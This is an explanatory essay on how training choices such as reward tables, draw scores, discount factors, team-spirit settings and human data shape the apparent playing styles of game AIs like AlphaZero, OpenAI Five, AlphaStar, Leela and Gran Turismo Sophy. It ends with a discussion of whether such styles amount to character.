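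Only part of this explanation has evidence behind it. AlphaZero's training gave no reward for material, and it's a strong inference that this made the program more willing to give up pieces. The role of averaging is conjecture. Silver and colleagues say only that it "may allow" the search to work well with a neural network, and they don't discuss sacrifices. They tested playing strength, and found that AlphaZero beat Stockfish and gained more than Stockfish did from extra thinking time. Those results are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging. To find out what causes the sacrifices, someone would have to run the same network with a worst-case search and count how often each version gives up material. Silver and colleagues report no such experiment.

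### What a draw is worth

A simpler cause of apparent boldness is the score for a draw. Suppose an agent can choose between a sharp line and a quiet one, with these invented chances:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is worth 0 | Value if a draw is worth −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp line | 45% | 25% | 30% | **0.15** | **0.125** |
| Quiet line | 20% | 76% | 4% | **0.16** | **0.084** |

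A line's value is the chance of winning, minus the chance of losing, plus the chance of a draw times whatever a draw is worth. The quiet line is slightly better when a draw is worth 0, but a penalty of just over 0.02 is enough to reverse the order, and at −0.1 the sharp line is clearly better. A spectator would call the agent that values draws at 0 solid and the one that values them at −0.1 adventurous, although both have the same chess knowledge.

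AlphaZero's network gave a single number for each position. A value of +0.16 doesn't show how likely a draw is, so nobody could accurately apply a new draw score to the finished network. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's published method, can report the chances of a win, draw and loss separately. A sample output in Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand games. With those figures, anyone can recalculate the position's value for a new draw score without retraining the network.

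*The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes a setting for how much a draw is worth to White. A value of 0 gives ordinary chess scoring, and −1 gives the scoring of an Armageddon game, a tie-break in which a draw counts as a win for Black. Under Armageddon scoring, the sharp line in the table is worth −0.10 to White and the quiet line −0.60, so White does better to attack. If a draw is instead worth −0.1 to White, it is worth 0.1 to Black, and a Black player with the same two lines would value the quiet one at 0.236 and the sharp one at 0.175. The same program, on one setting, can therefore look daring as White and careful as Black.

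Leela also has a "contempt" setting, the traditional name for playing as if the opponent were weaker and therefore avoiding draws. It changes the estimated chances of each result, not the value of a draw. Against a weak opponent, the sharp line might win 70 per cent of games and lose 15 per cent, while the quiet line wins 35 per cent and loses 2 per cent. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw still 0, the sharp line scores 0.55 and the quiet line 0.33.

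In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, Sadler (2024) describes searching for openings against an imaginary opponent rated 400 points below him (roughly 2300 against 2700), a gap at which the stronger player normally scores about 91 per cent. He called the resulting player "Crazy Leela" and says the program sharpens its play to a degree that suits the rating difference.

The developers later found a bug that had reduced the contempt of networks with a naturally higher draw rate, according to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024). A user who compared two networks at the same contempt setting could have mistaken the bug's effect for a difference in temperament.

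Leela's settings are good evidence that the same network can play in a different style when its scoring changes, although it comes from the developers and an enthusiastic user, who did not count sacrifices in a controlled test. The settings don't explain AlphaZero's attacks, because AlphaZero had no penalty for draws.

### Slack moves in won games

In Go, by contrast, an agent can seem hardly to be trying. Players surround territory to score points, and whoever has more at the end wins, even by half a point. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, sometimes gave points away when it was ahead. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust quotes *Nature* as saying that the algorithm "seems to be holding back its power".

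AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Suppose it leads by ten points and can either invade or play a solid move. Invading would probably increase the lead but leaves a 3 per cent chance of losing the game. The solid move gives up three points and leaves a 1 per cent chance. A player who wants the largest possible victory might invade, but AlphaGo would choose the solid move, because winning by seven points counts the same as winning by twelve.

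Slack moves don't always make a win safer, though. Late in a game, several moves may all win with near certainty, one by five points and another by half a point. The choice then depends on small irregularities in the network and the search. A spectator may still admire the half-point move as calm.

AlphaGo's play looked very different when it was losing. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf picks out moves 87 and 161 of the fourth game against Lee, which AlphaGo lost. Both were threats that an opponent could easily refute, and such threats lose points or use up later opportunities. Kierulf describes a fall from godlike play to "kyu-level petulance", kyu being the amateur grades. Yet AlphaGo's objective was the same throughout. For AlphaGo, a defeat by twenty points was no worse than a defeat by two, so once it was losing it had no reason to avoid wasting points, as a player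 who cares about the margin would.

AlphaGo first learned from 30 million moves by human experts, but its slackness probably doesn't come from them, since humans tend to maximise territory, as *Nature* noted. It more likely comes from the later training, which rewarded only wins.

### Why OpenAI Five fought so early

OpenAI Five's reward table gives −0.6 for killing an enemy hero. Berner and colleagues explain that a kill already brings a lot of gold and experience, which the table also rewards, so they reduced the total. Killing was still well rewarded. If a kill brings 300 gold and 400 points of experience (again, invented figures), the gold adds 1.8 and the experience 0.8, so the killer gains 2.0 after the deduction. Because the algorithm subtracts the enemy team's average reward, the victim's penalty of 1 for dying also adds 0.2 to the reward of every hero on the killer's side.

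The table was less encouraging about injury. It valued a hero with a fraction *x* of its full health at

$$\frac{x + 1 - (1 - x)^4}{2}$$

which makes the last few points of health about five times as costly to lose as the first few. Such a schedule might seem likely to produce caution. Yet Berner and colleagues write that people are often careful with a badly injured hero, whereas OpenAI Five seemed to judge very finely when an attack with one was worth the risk. This part of its boldness developed in spite of the entry most directly concerned with it.

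OpenAI also trained a small agent whose only reward was the result of the game. It learned much more slowly, but came to beat a hand-written program consistently. After watching its games, the team thought it played the early stages less effectively and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. That suggests group fighting can develop without the reward table, while skilled early play may depend on it. However, the win-only agent also had a much longer time horizon, which may explain some of the differences.

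The time horizon comes from the discount factor, a number γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *n* decisions from now counts for γⁿ of its full value. It has lost half its value when γⁿ = 0.5, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma}$$

OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions a second. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.998, a reward loses half its value when it is 346 decisions away, or about 46 seconds. With γ = 0.9997, that takes 2,310 decisions, or about five minutes. Suppose the agent can choose between a fight worth 2 immediately and preparations that bring 5 five minutes later. At 0.998, the preparations are worth about 0.06, so the agent fights and looks impulsive to a spectator. At 0.9997, they are worth about 2.5, so it prepares and looks patient.

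Berner and colleagues express the horizon as the time per decision divided by 1 − γ. They lengthened it from 60 to 840 seconds while training OpenAI Five, which corresponds to half-lives of about 42 seconds and nearly ten minutes. The agent's style also became more patient. Early versions went for large group fights instead of building up resources. They won in under 20 minutes if they got ahead, and otherwise often lost slowly. Later versions gathered resources more like human players do. The longer horizon may have contributed, but so may everything else the policy learned in those months. When OpenAI continued one agent's training with several horizons, the versions with longer horizons won more games, but the team didn't report whether they also fought less.

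At one stage the agents habitually sent all five heroes down a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases, to fight whoever they met. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning heroes to lanes during training and penalizing them 0.15 for every second spent elsewhere. A minute in the wrong lane carried a nominal penalty of 9, compared with a reward of 5 for winning the game. In a later test the assignments brought little benefit, so the penalty may not have been necessary.

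An agent that cared only about winning would also consider the score when deciding whether to fight. Suppose a team that is ahead has an 80 per cent chance of winning the game if it waits. A fight that it wins 60 per cent of the time would raise this to 90 per cent, but losing the fight would reduce it to 40. Fighting gives it a 70 per cent chance on average, so it should wait. Suppose a team that is behind has a 20 per cent chance if it waits. It would win a fight only 40 per cent of the time, but winning would raise its chance to 50 per cent and losing would reduce it only to 5. Fighting gives it a 23 per cent chance on average, so it should fight.

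This matches JerAx's account, in which OpenAI Five took more risks when it was behind. But the developers, Berner and colleagues, write that as the agent improved, it applied pressure when it had a large advantage and avoided fights to gather resources when it was behind. They may both be right, since the developers were describing months of training and JerAx was describing his own match. Still, it would be unwise to try to explain why the agent took more risks when behind while the best witnesses disagree about whether it did.

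The restricted game probably encouraged early fights too. Human teams can use some of the heroes it left out, and the missing items that let one player control several units, to collect gold or attack buildings away from a team that is better at fighting. Without them, OpenAI Five's opponents had fewer ways to avoid a fight. This is a guess, because OpenAI didn't test how the restrictions affected style. It tested only how the number of heroes affected learning, and found that early training was about 20 per cent slower with 80 heroes than with 17.

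OpenAI Five may also have fought more often partly because its coordination made it better at fighting. The five copies of the policy shared nearly all their information and pooled part of what each had processed. They reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with roughly 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. Five heroes that attack together can take fights that would be too risky for human players, who may hesitate because they have to agree to act when they notice an opening.

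### Sharing gold and buying back

The apparent unselfishness has a more direct explanation in the "team spirit" setting, written τ. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

If one hero earns 3 and its four teammates earn nothing, the average is 0.6. With τ = 0, the first hero keeps all 3. With τ = 0.3, it receives 2.28 and each teammate receives 0.18. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.6. During training, OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1.

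At the final setting, a hero that leaves gold to a teammate gives up no reward. A death lowers the reward of each of the five heroes by 0.2, whichever of them dies, so if one of two heroes is going to die, the penalty gives neither a reason to save itself rather than the other. The policy can let the less useful one die. The formula leaves that hero no private interest to give up, though spectators might see its death as a noble sacrifice.

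However, team spirit means only that the best use of gold is whatever helps the whole team most, which may not be an equal split. Spectators of the OG match saw an even distribution in the early game. Berner and colleagues report that as the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. Both patterns are compatible with τ = 1, so the setting explains why the heroes didn't compete for gold, but not how they divided it.

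OpenAI started with more selfish heroes because, when all rewards are shared, a hero's reward changes with events it had no part in, which makes it hard to learn which of its own actions helped. In small experiments that measured skill rather than generosity, beginners progressed fastest when they were completely selfish, and a τ of 0.5 worked better once the agents had improved. OpenAI also briefly varied τ at random from game to game and showed the policy the current value, hoping to produce some very selfless games and some very selfish ones. This didn't seem to help, and they turned it off. If they had continued, a single network might have learned to play generously or greedily depending on the τ it was given.

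The policy learned to buy back frequently. A script controlled buybacks at first, but OpenAI handed the decision to the policy on 14 December 2018, four months before the match against OG. When the team first tried switching every training game at once, the policy used buybacks worse than the script had, and began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused them. The team then gradually increased the share of training games with the change from none to all.

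The reward table may help explain why the policy bought back so readily. It rewarded a hero for gaining gold but had no penalty for spending it. A buyback could therefore reduce the reward only indirectly, by leaving the hero less gold for later purchases, while the benefits of returning to the game began at once. Berner and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI Five used up resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. They didn't test whether the reward caused either habit, but they say it probably influenced the style of play, which they found difficult to analyse rigorously.

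### Styles that designers asked for

DeepMind rewarded some agents in AlphaStar's earlier league for building a particular unit, which kept the league's strategies varied. Such a reward can also change how an agent appears to play. If an ordinary army would win 55 per cent of games and an army built around one unit would win 52 per cent, then with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, they would be worth an average of 0.10 and 0.04 per game. A bonus of 0.1 for building the unit would raise the second figure to 0.14. The agent would then choose the slightly weaker army, and an opponent would see a player stubbornly attached to one unit.

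DeepMind picked the agents for the 2018 matches from this league, so some of the preferences that professionals noticed could have come about this way. The games alone aren't enough to tell, since an agent may also build many of one unit simply because that works.

Gran Turismo Sophy's designers changed the racing agent's incentives and measured the effect on its style. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent, which Sony AI trained to race against the best human players of the game Gran Turismo. It learned from its own driving and not from human demonstrations, according to a later Sony AI account. Its reward included progress around the track and overtaking, with penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall, losing traction and colliding with other cars.

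Collisions were hard to penalise because racing stewards decide who is to blame for a crash, and their judgments depend heavily on context. Wurman and colleagues tried to write penalties that assigned blame in a similar way, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The team then penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for collisions that were probably unacceptable.

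Sony AI took several attempts to get Sophy's level of aggression right. According to its *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*, the agents were still crashing into opponents to push them aside just over a week before their first public event, in July 2021. Expert players warned that the organisers would throw the agents out. The team changed the training settings, trained new agents and tested them to select the best. Sony's Michael Spranger told Digital Trends that the new agents lost because they were "not aggressive enough and timid". After further changes, Sophy won in October.

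Wurman and colleagues also trained versions without parts of the collision penalty. Each version drove ten races, four cars against four, against copies of the October agent, and the researchers counted points and "questionable collisions". The versions with weaker penalties were notably more aggressive. The choice of training opponents also mattered. An agent trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

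Sophy's developers trained it against a mixture of opponents, including earlier agents, because racing against copies of itself was not enough. Human drivers sometimes brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent used only to its own timing may run into the back of them. How considerately an agent drives can therefore depend on which opponents it trained against, even when the penalties stay the same.

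### Is a trait with a known cause still a trait?

If Sophy keeps its distance because of a collision penalty, someone may object that what looks like politeness to other drivers is only the effect of that penalty. On this view, tracing an apparent trait to a training setting shows that the agent never had the trait.

Finding the cause of a trait doesn't generally show that the trait isn't real. Human temperament has causes too, among them genes, hormones and upbringing, and a timid child is still timid after a psychologist discovers why.

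But the kind of cause matters. A chess player who needs only a draw to win a tournament will probably choose the quiet line. A draw is as good as a win in that game, so the quiet line in the earlier table is worth 0.92 and the other 0.40. We would attribute the choice to the player's situation rather than a change in temperament. Leela's draw score works in much the same way. Someone sets this incentive before the game, and resetting it changes the play immediately. The objection is fair here, because "bold" describes Leela combined with its setting, and there is no reason to expect the boldness to remain when the setting changes.

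Sophy's collision penalty changed the network during training, and the finished agent keeps its distance without any further training reward. Team spirit also had its effect during training, and OpenAI Five's heroes were not sharing rewards when they played OG. These causes are more like upbringing than like the standings in a tournament, because they left a tendency that now belongs to the trained agent.

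The designers chose how the agents were trained, and Sony selected the ones that turned out best, so the agents' polite behavior is poor evidence of anything they worked out for themselves. The behavior is still real, just as a dog's gentleness is real even though breeders selected for it.

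## Does learning without human examples make play unlike human play?

Strong players called both AlphaZero's and AlphaStar's play strange, although AlphaZero never saw a human game and AlphaStar began by learning from 971,000 of them. A lack of human examples therefore can't be the whole explanation. DeepMind examined how human data affected AlphaStar's play by training versions of it on different amounts, including one that used none.

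### AlphaStar with and without human games

Vinyals and colleagues ran this test in a simplified setting. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on one map, the league contained only main agents, and reinforcement learning stopped after ten billion steps. They rated each version by its results against a fixed set of test agents, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Version | How it used human games | Rating |
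|---|---|---|
| No human data | Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation alone | Copied them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards | 936 |
| Human starting point | Began reinforcement learning from the imitator | 1,020 |
| With a penalty | As above, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator's action probabilities | 1,400 |
| With strategy statistics | As above, with rewards for following build orders and unit choices from human games | 1,540 |

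StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" computer opponent had a rating of 418, and the version without human data was rated well below that. By the formula Vinyals and colleagues use to relate ratings to results, that version would beat the pure imitator in about one game in forty.

They illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages using them before the agent can learn what they are good for. To get past this stage by chance, it would have to take thousands of suitable actions in the right order.

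Starting from an agent trained to imitate humans made the largest difference, raising the score after reinforcement learning from 149 to 1,020. Most of that strength came from imitation, since the imitator alone scored 936 and reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Penalising departures from the imitator added another 380 points, enough to win about 83 per cent of games against the version without the penalty. DeepMind explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so without a restraint, training concentrates on the easy ones, and the rest look increasingly weak because the agent has stopped practising them.

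The test was short compared with the full league, in which each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or roughly 190 billion steps. A longer run without human data might have gone better, though DeepMind thought a system with no prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. The ratings also measure only strength, and nobody described how the 149-point version played.

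The test does establish that the AlphaStar that people admired depended on human play throughout its training. Its "unorthodox" style departed from a human base. Some of its restraint also seems to have come from human play. The interface let AlphaStar select units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than a person can, but in practice it didn't seem to exploit this, and Vinyals and colleagues attribute that restraint to the human games.

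### How a league loses its variety

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes Tencent's attempt to build an agent like AlphaStar with much less computing power. The agent played only Zerg against Zerg and began by imitating 309,571 human games. The team then copied AlphaStar's league, using one main agent and four exploiters. Within five days the whole league relied mainly on the same five kinds of unit, and other units were disappearing. An earlier design that ran for more than 20 days ended up much the same.

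Han and colleagues went back to the human games to restore the variety. They selected six overlapping sets of games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers, and trained a separate imitator on each. These six imitators became starting points for specialist opponents. They also added new kinds of exploiter that continued training from promising older agents instead of starting again. Agents in the league then used a much wider range of units. The two changes weren't tested separately, so the six imitators may explain only part of the increase.

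The main agent's opening build orders still drifted from the recorded human ones, even though a reward for following them applied a quarter of the time. When the team applied that reward in every game for two days, the build orders stayed close to the human ones but the agent improved much more slowly, so some departure from human play was evidently useful.

Other departures from human play were habits learned against particular training partners. At one stage, TStarBot-X built anti-air defences whenever its opponent walled off its base, even before any flying units had appeared. A strong exploiter in the league at that time tended to wall itself in and then attack with Mutalisks, which fly. The defences were a sensible response to that exploiter, though a human opponent might have seen them as eccentricity or remarkable foresight. Kelazhur attributed AlphaStar's unusual play to its league,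 and some of that play could also have developed in response to particular training partners.

AlphaStar was more inventive in some match-ups than in others. Han and colleagues reviewed replays of its games against people and found that its Zerg agent built only four kinds of unit in all its matches against other Zerg players. They suggest that good play in that match-up may not need more variety, or that exploring it is difficult.

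### What AlphaZero rediscovered

AlphaZero offers a cleaner test, because any resemblance between its chess and human chess can't come from copying. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts inside its network. They drew positions from 100,000 recorded games and used a program to calculate the value of various concepts in each position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety or an overall score for the position, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8.

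The researchers then tried to predict each concept from the network's internal activity, using a deliberately simple formula called a linear probe:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

Here **z** is the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer of the network produces for a position, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A penalty kept most of the weights at or near zero, so the probe used only a small part of the layer. If the probe predicts a concept well in positions it wasn't fitted to, the layer contains that information in an accessible form. For concepts with a range of values, McGrath and colleagues measured the probe's success by *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. They repeated this for every layer at many stages of training. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board and to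 random numbers.

Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score. By step 64,000 of a million, *r*² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts became easier to predict from about step 32,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from these concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each piece, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns. When they used broader concepts, material became important from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety and mobility from about 32,000. The researchers treat these weights as a stand-in for AlphaZero's style, and by that measure it went through a phase of focusing on material, as many human beginners do.

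Finding information with a probe doesn't prove that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. The researchers chose the concepts in advance, so they could find only human ideas, whatever else the network had learned.

One of their results does suggest that AlphaZero moved away from conventional chess. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material imbalance became harder to predict from the network's later layers. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers describes AlphaZero's treatment of material as moving towards Stockfish's during training and later away from it. That fits AlphaZero's willingness to give up pieces, although the later layers may still hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

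### The order in which openings appeared

For about the first 25,000 training steps, the network gave all 20 of White's possible first moves similar probabilities. It then quickly began to favour the two that people have played most, 1.e4 and 1.d4, which advance a central pawn two squares. The rise of 1.e4 took about 10,000 steps, or one per cent of the training. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to 1.e4 rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

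AlphaZero had developed a basic sense of material slightly earlier, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. This order makes sense, because a better opening helps little if the player soon loses a rook. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reached a compatible view before he saw these measurements. After studying random samples of games between successive versions, he thought the 16,000-step version often lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged exchanges of pieces.

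Human opening theory developed in the opposite direction. AlphaZero began with every move and narrowed its choice, while people began with 1.e4 and gradually accepted alternatives. Entropy, a measure of how widely a choice is spread, shows the contrast. If move *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An even choice among the 20 possible first moves in chess has an entropy of 4.32 bits. Over three training runs, AlphaZero's first move narrowed to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, about as varied as an even choice among seven or eight moves. In recorded human games, the entropy rose from 0.33 bits in the period from 1400 to 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to going from little more than one move to nearly four. AlphaZero's training games included random noise, which keeps its entropy up, so the fact that its play narrowed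 while human play broadened is more informative than the remaining gap between them.

Separate runs did not always settle on the same openings. In the Ruy Lopez, White attacks a knight with a bishop on the third move. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, which challenges the bishop with a pawn, and the main alternative is 3...Nf6, known as the Berlin defence. Four runs with different random starting points ended with these probabilities:

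| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

McGrath and colleagues didn't find the split surprising, because the two replies don't differ much in quality according to chess theory. All four networks learned a respectable human defence through self-play, but which one they learned seems to have been a matter of chance. The networks might still share a character if they differ only in this one opening. Nenad Tomašev, one of the researchers, told Doggers that results agreed across runs to some extent, but by no means completely.

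OpenAI Five also came to resemble human players in some ways as it improved, such as by concentrating resources on its strongest heroes. This is weaker evidence of independent rediscovery because the designers built human opinions about good play into the rewards and, for part of the training, assigned heroes to lanes.

### Where the agents left human play behind

A system can learn from human games and still choose moves that hardly any person would. The most famous inhuman move in any of these games, AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, astonished Lee and the commentators. DeepMind has said that AlphaGo put the chance of a person playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo could estimate this because its policy network had started by learning from human games, but its search and value estimate favoured the move anyway.

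AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go from self-play alone. For *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), DeepMind also trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. The second network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its first day of training. AlphaGo Zero still rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, though it later favored its own variations. It was slow to learn ladders, a simple chasing pattern that people learn as beginners.

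Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to isolate what AlphaZero knows about chess that people don't. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a list of weights **v** that would score the network's internal activity higher at every step *t* of the preferred line:

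$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$$

The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign a rejected one. Each list of weights represents one candidate concept, a pattern that might explain why AlphaZero chose that plan. Among the lists that met the condition, the method chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which kept the list as simple as possible.

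Schut and colleagues tested each candidate concept by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. This version at first seldom chose the right moves in such positions, and they kept the concept only if it then did better in positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

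Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers and supporting calculations, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The published percentages imply that they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the answers and 24 of 52 afterwards. One player improved from 0 to 5 out of 12, and another only from 6 to 7 out of 16.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and there was no control group of comparable grandmasters who went through the same stages without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice or from easier puzzles. The study had only four players, so the result is encouraging evidence that people can learn these ideas, but not a reliable measure of how well.

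In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and planned to retreat to e3 afterward. Players have long used bishops to provoke pawn moves in this way. The less familiar idea came later in AlphaZero's calculations, where Black's pawn on h6 left the king exposed enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and go on developing pieces. In another position, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

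Schut and colleagues suspect that the rules people learn, such as bringing the king to safety early, limit the plans they consider. AlphaZero learned without such rules. If they are right, its play looks alien largely because it gives familiar ideas unfamiliar priorities. The grandmasters' comments support this reading, since the players could usually explain why a plan was good once they had seen it.

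However, the method selected concepts that another player could learn, so it would tend to miss whatever is least human in AlphaZero's chess. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to find some patterns meaningful that make little sense to people. The study can't show how common such patterns are.

### Why the kind of game matters

Chess limits how strange a strong player can be. One side's gain is the other's loss, so a plan is only as good as its result against the best reply. If the Berlin defence is sound, Black can play it against anyone without agreeing with White on what the moves mean. In two-player games like this, all perfect strategies for one side get the same result against a perfect opponent. There may be several such strategies, which is how four training runs can split evenly over an opening and all play well.

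StarCraft II is also a two-player game, but it's so complicated that even the best agents play far from perfectly. That leaves more room for habits that work only against the opponents in a particular league.

When players have to cooperate, good play depends on what the partner expects. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents that train together will probably settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. But if one of them is paired with an agent from another training run, their choices will match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only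 one that both players can pick out without a prior agreement.

Hu and colleagues propose a training method, Other-Play, that prevents an agent from relying on arbitrary labels. In the lever game it shuffles the nine identical levers between partners, so the agent learns to choose the tenth. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours of the cards. Without this shuffling, agents can develop codes in which, for example, a hint about red means "discard your oldest card". Hu and colleagues found that one strong type of agent scored about 24 points out of 25 with the partner it had trained with, but fewer than 3 with agents of the same type from other training runs. Other-Play considerably raised the scores of agents paired across training runs, though people still found an Other-Play partner hard to trust.

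People can disrupt private conventions too. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. If both cooks have learned to walk clockwise around the counter, they never collide, so neither learns what to do when someone comes the other way. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained agents through self-play in a simplified version of the game. These agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human behaviour were better partners for people.

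In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and each usually needs support from some of the others to make progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents without human data to play versions of the game that don't allow messages. Their agent outperformed strong humans in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, self-play produced agents whose play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. An agent could play well with others trained the same way and still misjudge what human players were likely to do.

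In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with this much as DeepMind had with AlphaStar, by penalising departures from a model of human play. They entered two agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Human data mainly helped the agent find good strategies in StarCraft II, but in Diplomacy it also kept the agents' play compatible with people's.

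OpenAI Five lies somewhere between these cases, because its two teams competed but the five heroes on each team had to cooperate. Its copies could have developed private signals that confused human teammates. But its developers were surprised by how easily it played alongside people, which suggests that it didn't depend heavily on such signals.

### Human play changes too

The comparison with human play also depends on the period of human play used. Experts long thought the Berlin defence slightly worse for Black than 3...a6, and it became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it successfully against Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. Two of the four AlphaZero networks also preferred the Berlin. Commentators might well have called that preference eccentric in 1990, but the opening was fashionable by the time AlphaZero appeared.

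People have since borrowed from AlphaZero. Sadler and Regan's book drew attention to how early it advances the pawns at the edges of the board, and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his play. The extent of this influence is harder to measure, because players were learning from other neural-network programs at the same time. Research on whether people have adopted AlphaZero's ideas is preliminary, according to Schut and colleagues. But each idea that players do adopt brings human play closer to AlphaZero's, so its old games look a little less alien.

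## What would a playing style have to be in order to count as character?

Players can learn a style from someone else or adopt one for a single opponent. Magnus Carlsen, for example, said that AlphaZero had influenced his play, but nobody concluded that his character had changed. Character seems to involve more than style, but commentators seldom explain what else it involves, and they often use the two words interchangeably.

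### Habit, style, disposition, temperament and character

An imaginary club player called Anna, who likes to attack, can illustrate the differences.

| Word | Meaning | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Something a person does regularly with little thought | She always answers 1.e4 with the same move |
| Playing style | A recognisable pattern in how a player chooses among moves that could each be reasonable | When a quiet move and an attacking move are both sound, she usually attacks |
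| Disposition | A tendency to behave in a certain way when certain conditions hold | If her opponent leaves his king in the centre, she will give up a pawn to open lines towards it |
| Temperament | A person's typical emotional reactions, partly inherited | Slow positions make her restless, and so do queues |
| Character | A fairly stable and connected set of dispositions that expresses what an agent cares about | When an opponent forgets to press his clock, she reminds him, because she doesn't want to win that way |

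In timed chess, a player presses a clock after each move to stop her own time and start her opponent's. If Anna's opponent forgets to press it, he keeps losing time while she waits. The rules don't require her to tell him, and telling him slightly lowers her chance of winning.

Anna keeps a disposition even when nothing brings it out, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. She might play all month against people who move their kings to safety early and still be ready to give up that pawn. Her style is a set of such dispositions for choosing between reasonable moves. Temperament is harder to attribute to a self-play agent, because nobody has shown that any of these agents has emotions. "Aggressive" can still describe how OpenAI Five plays, whether or not it has emotions.

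### Aristotle on practice and choice

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, compares acquiring good character to learning a skill. People become builders by building, and they become just by doing just acts. He adds that nobody can train a stone to move upwards, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. A self-play agent is more like a person than a stone in this respect, because practice gives it tendencies it did not start with.

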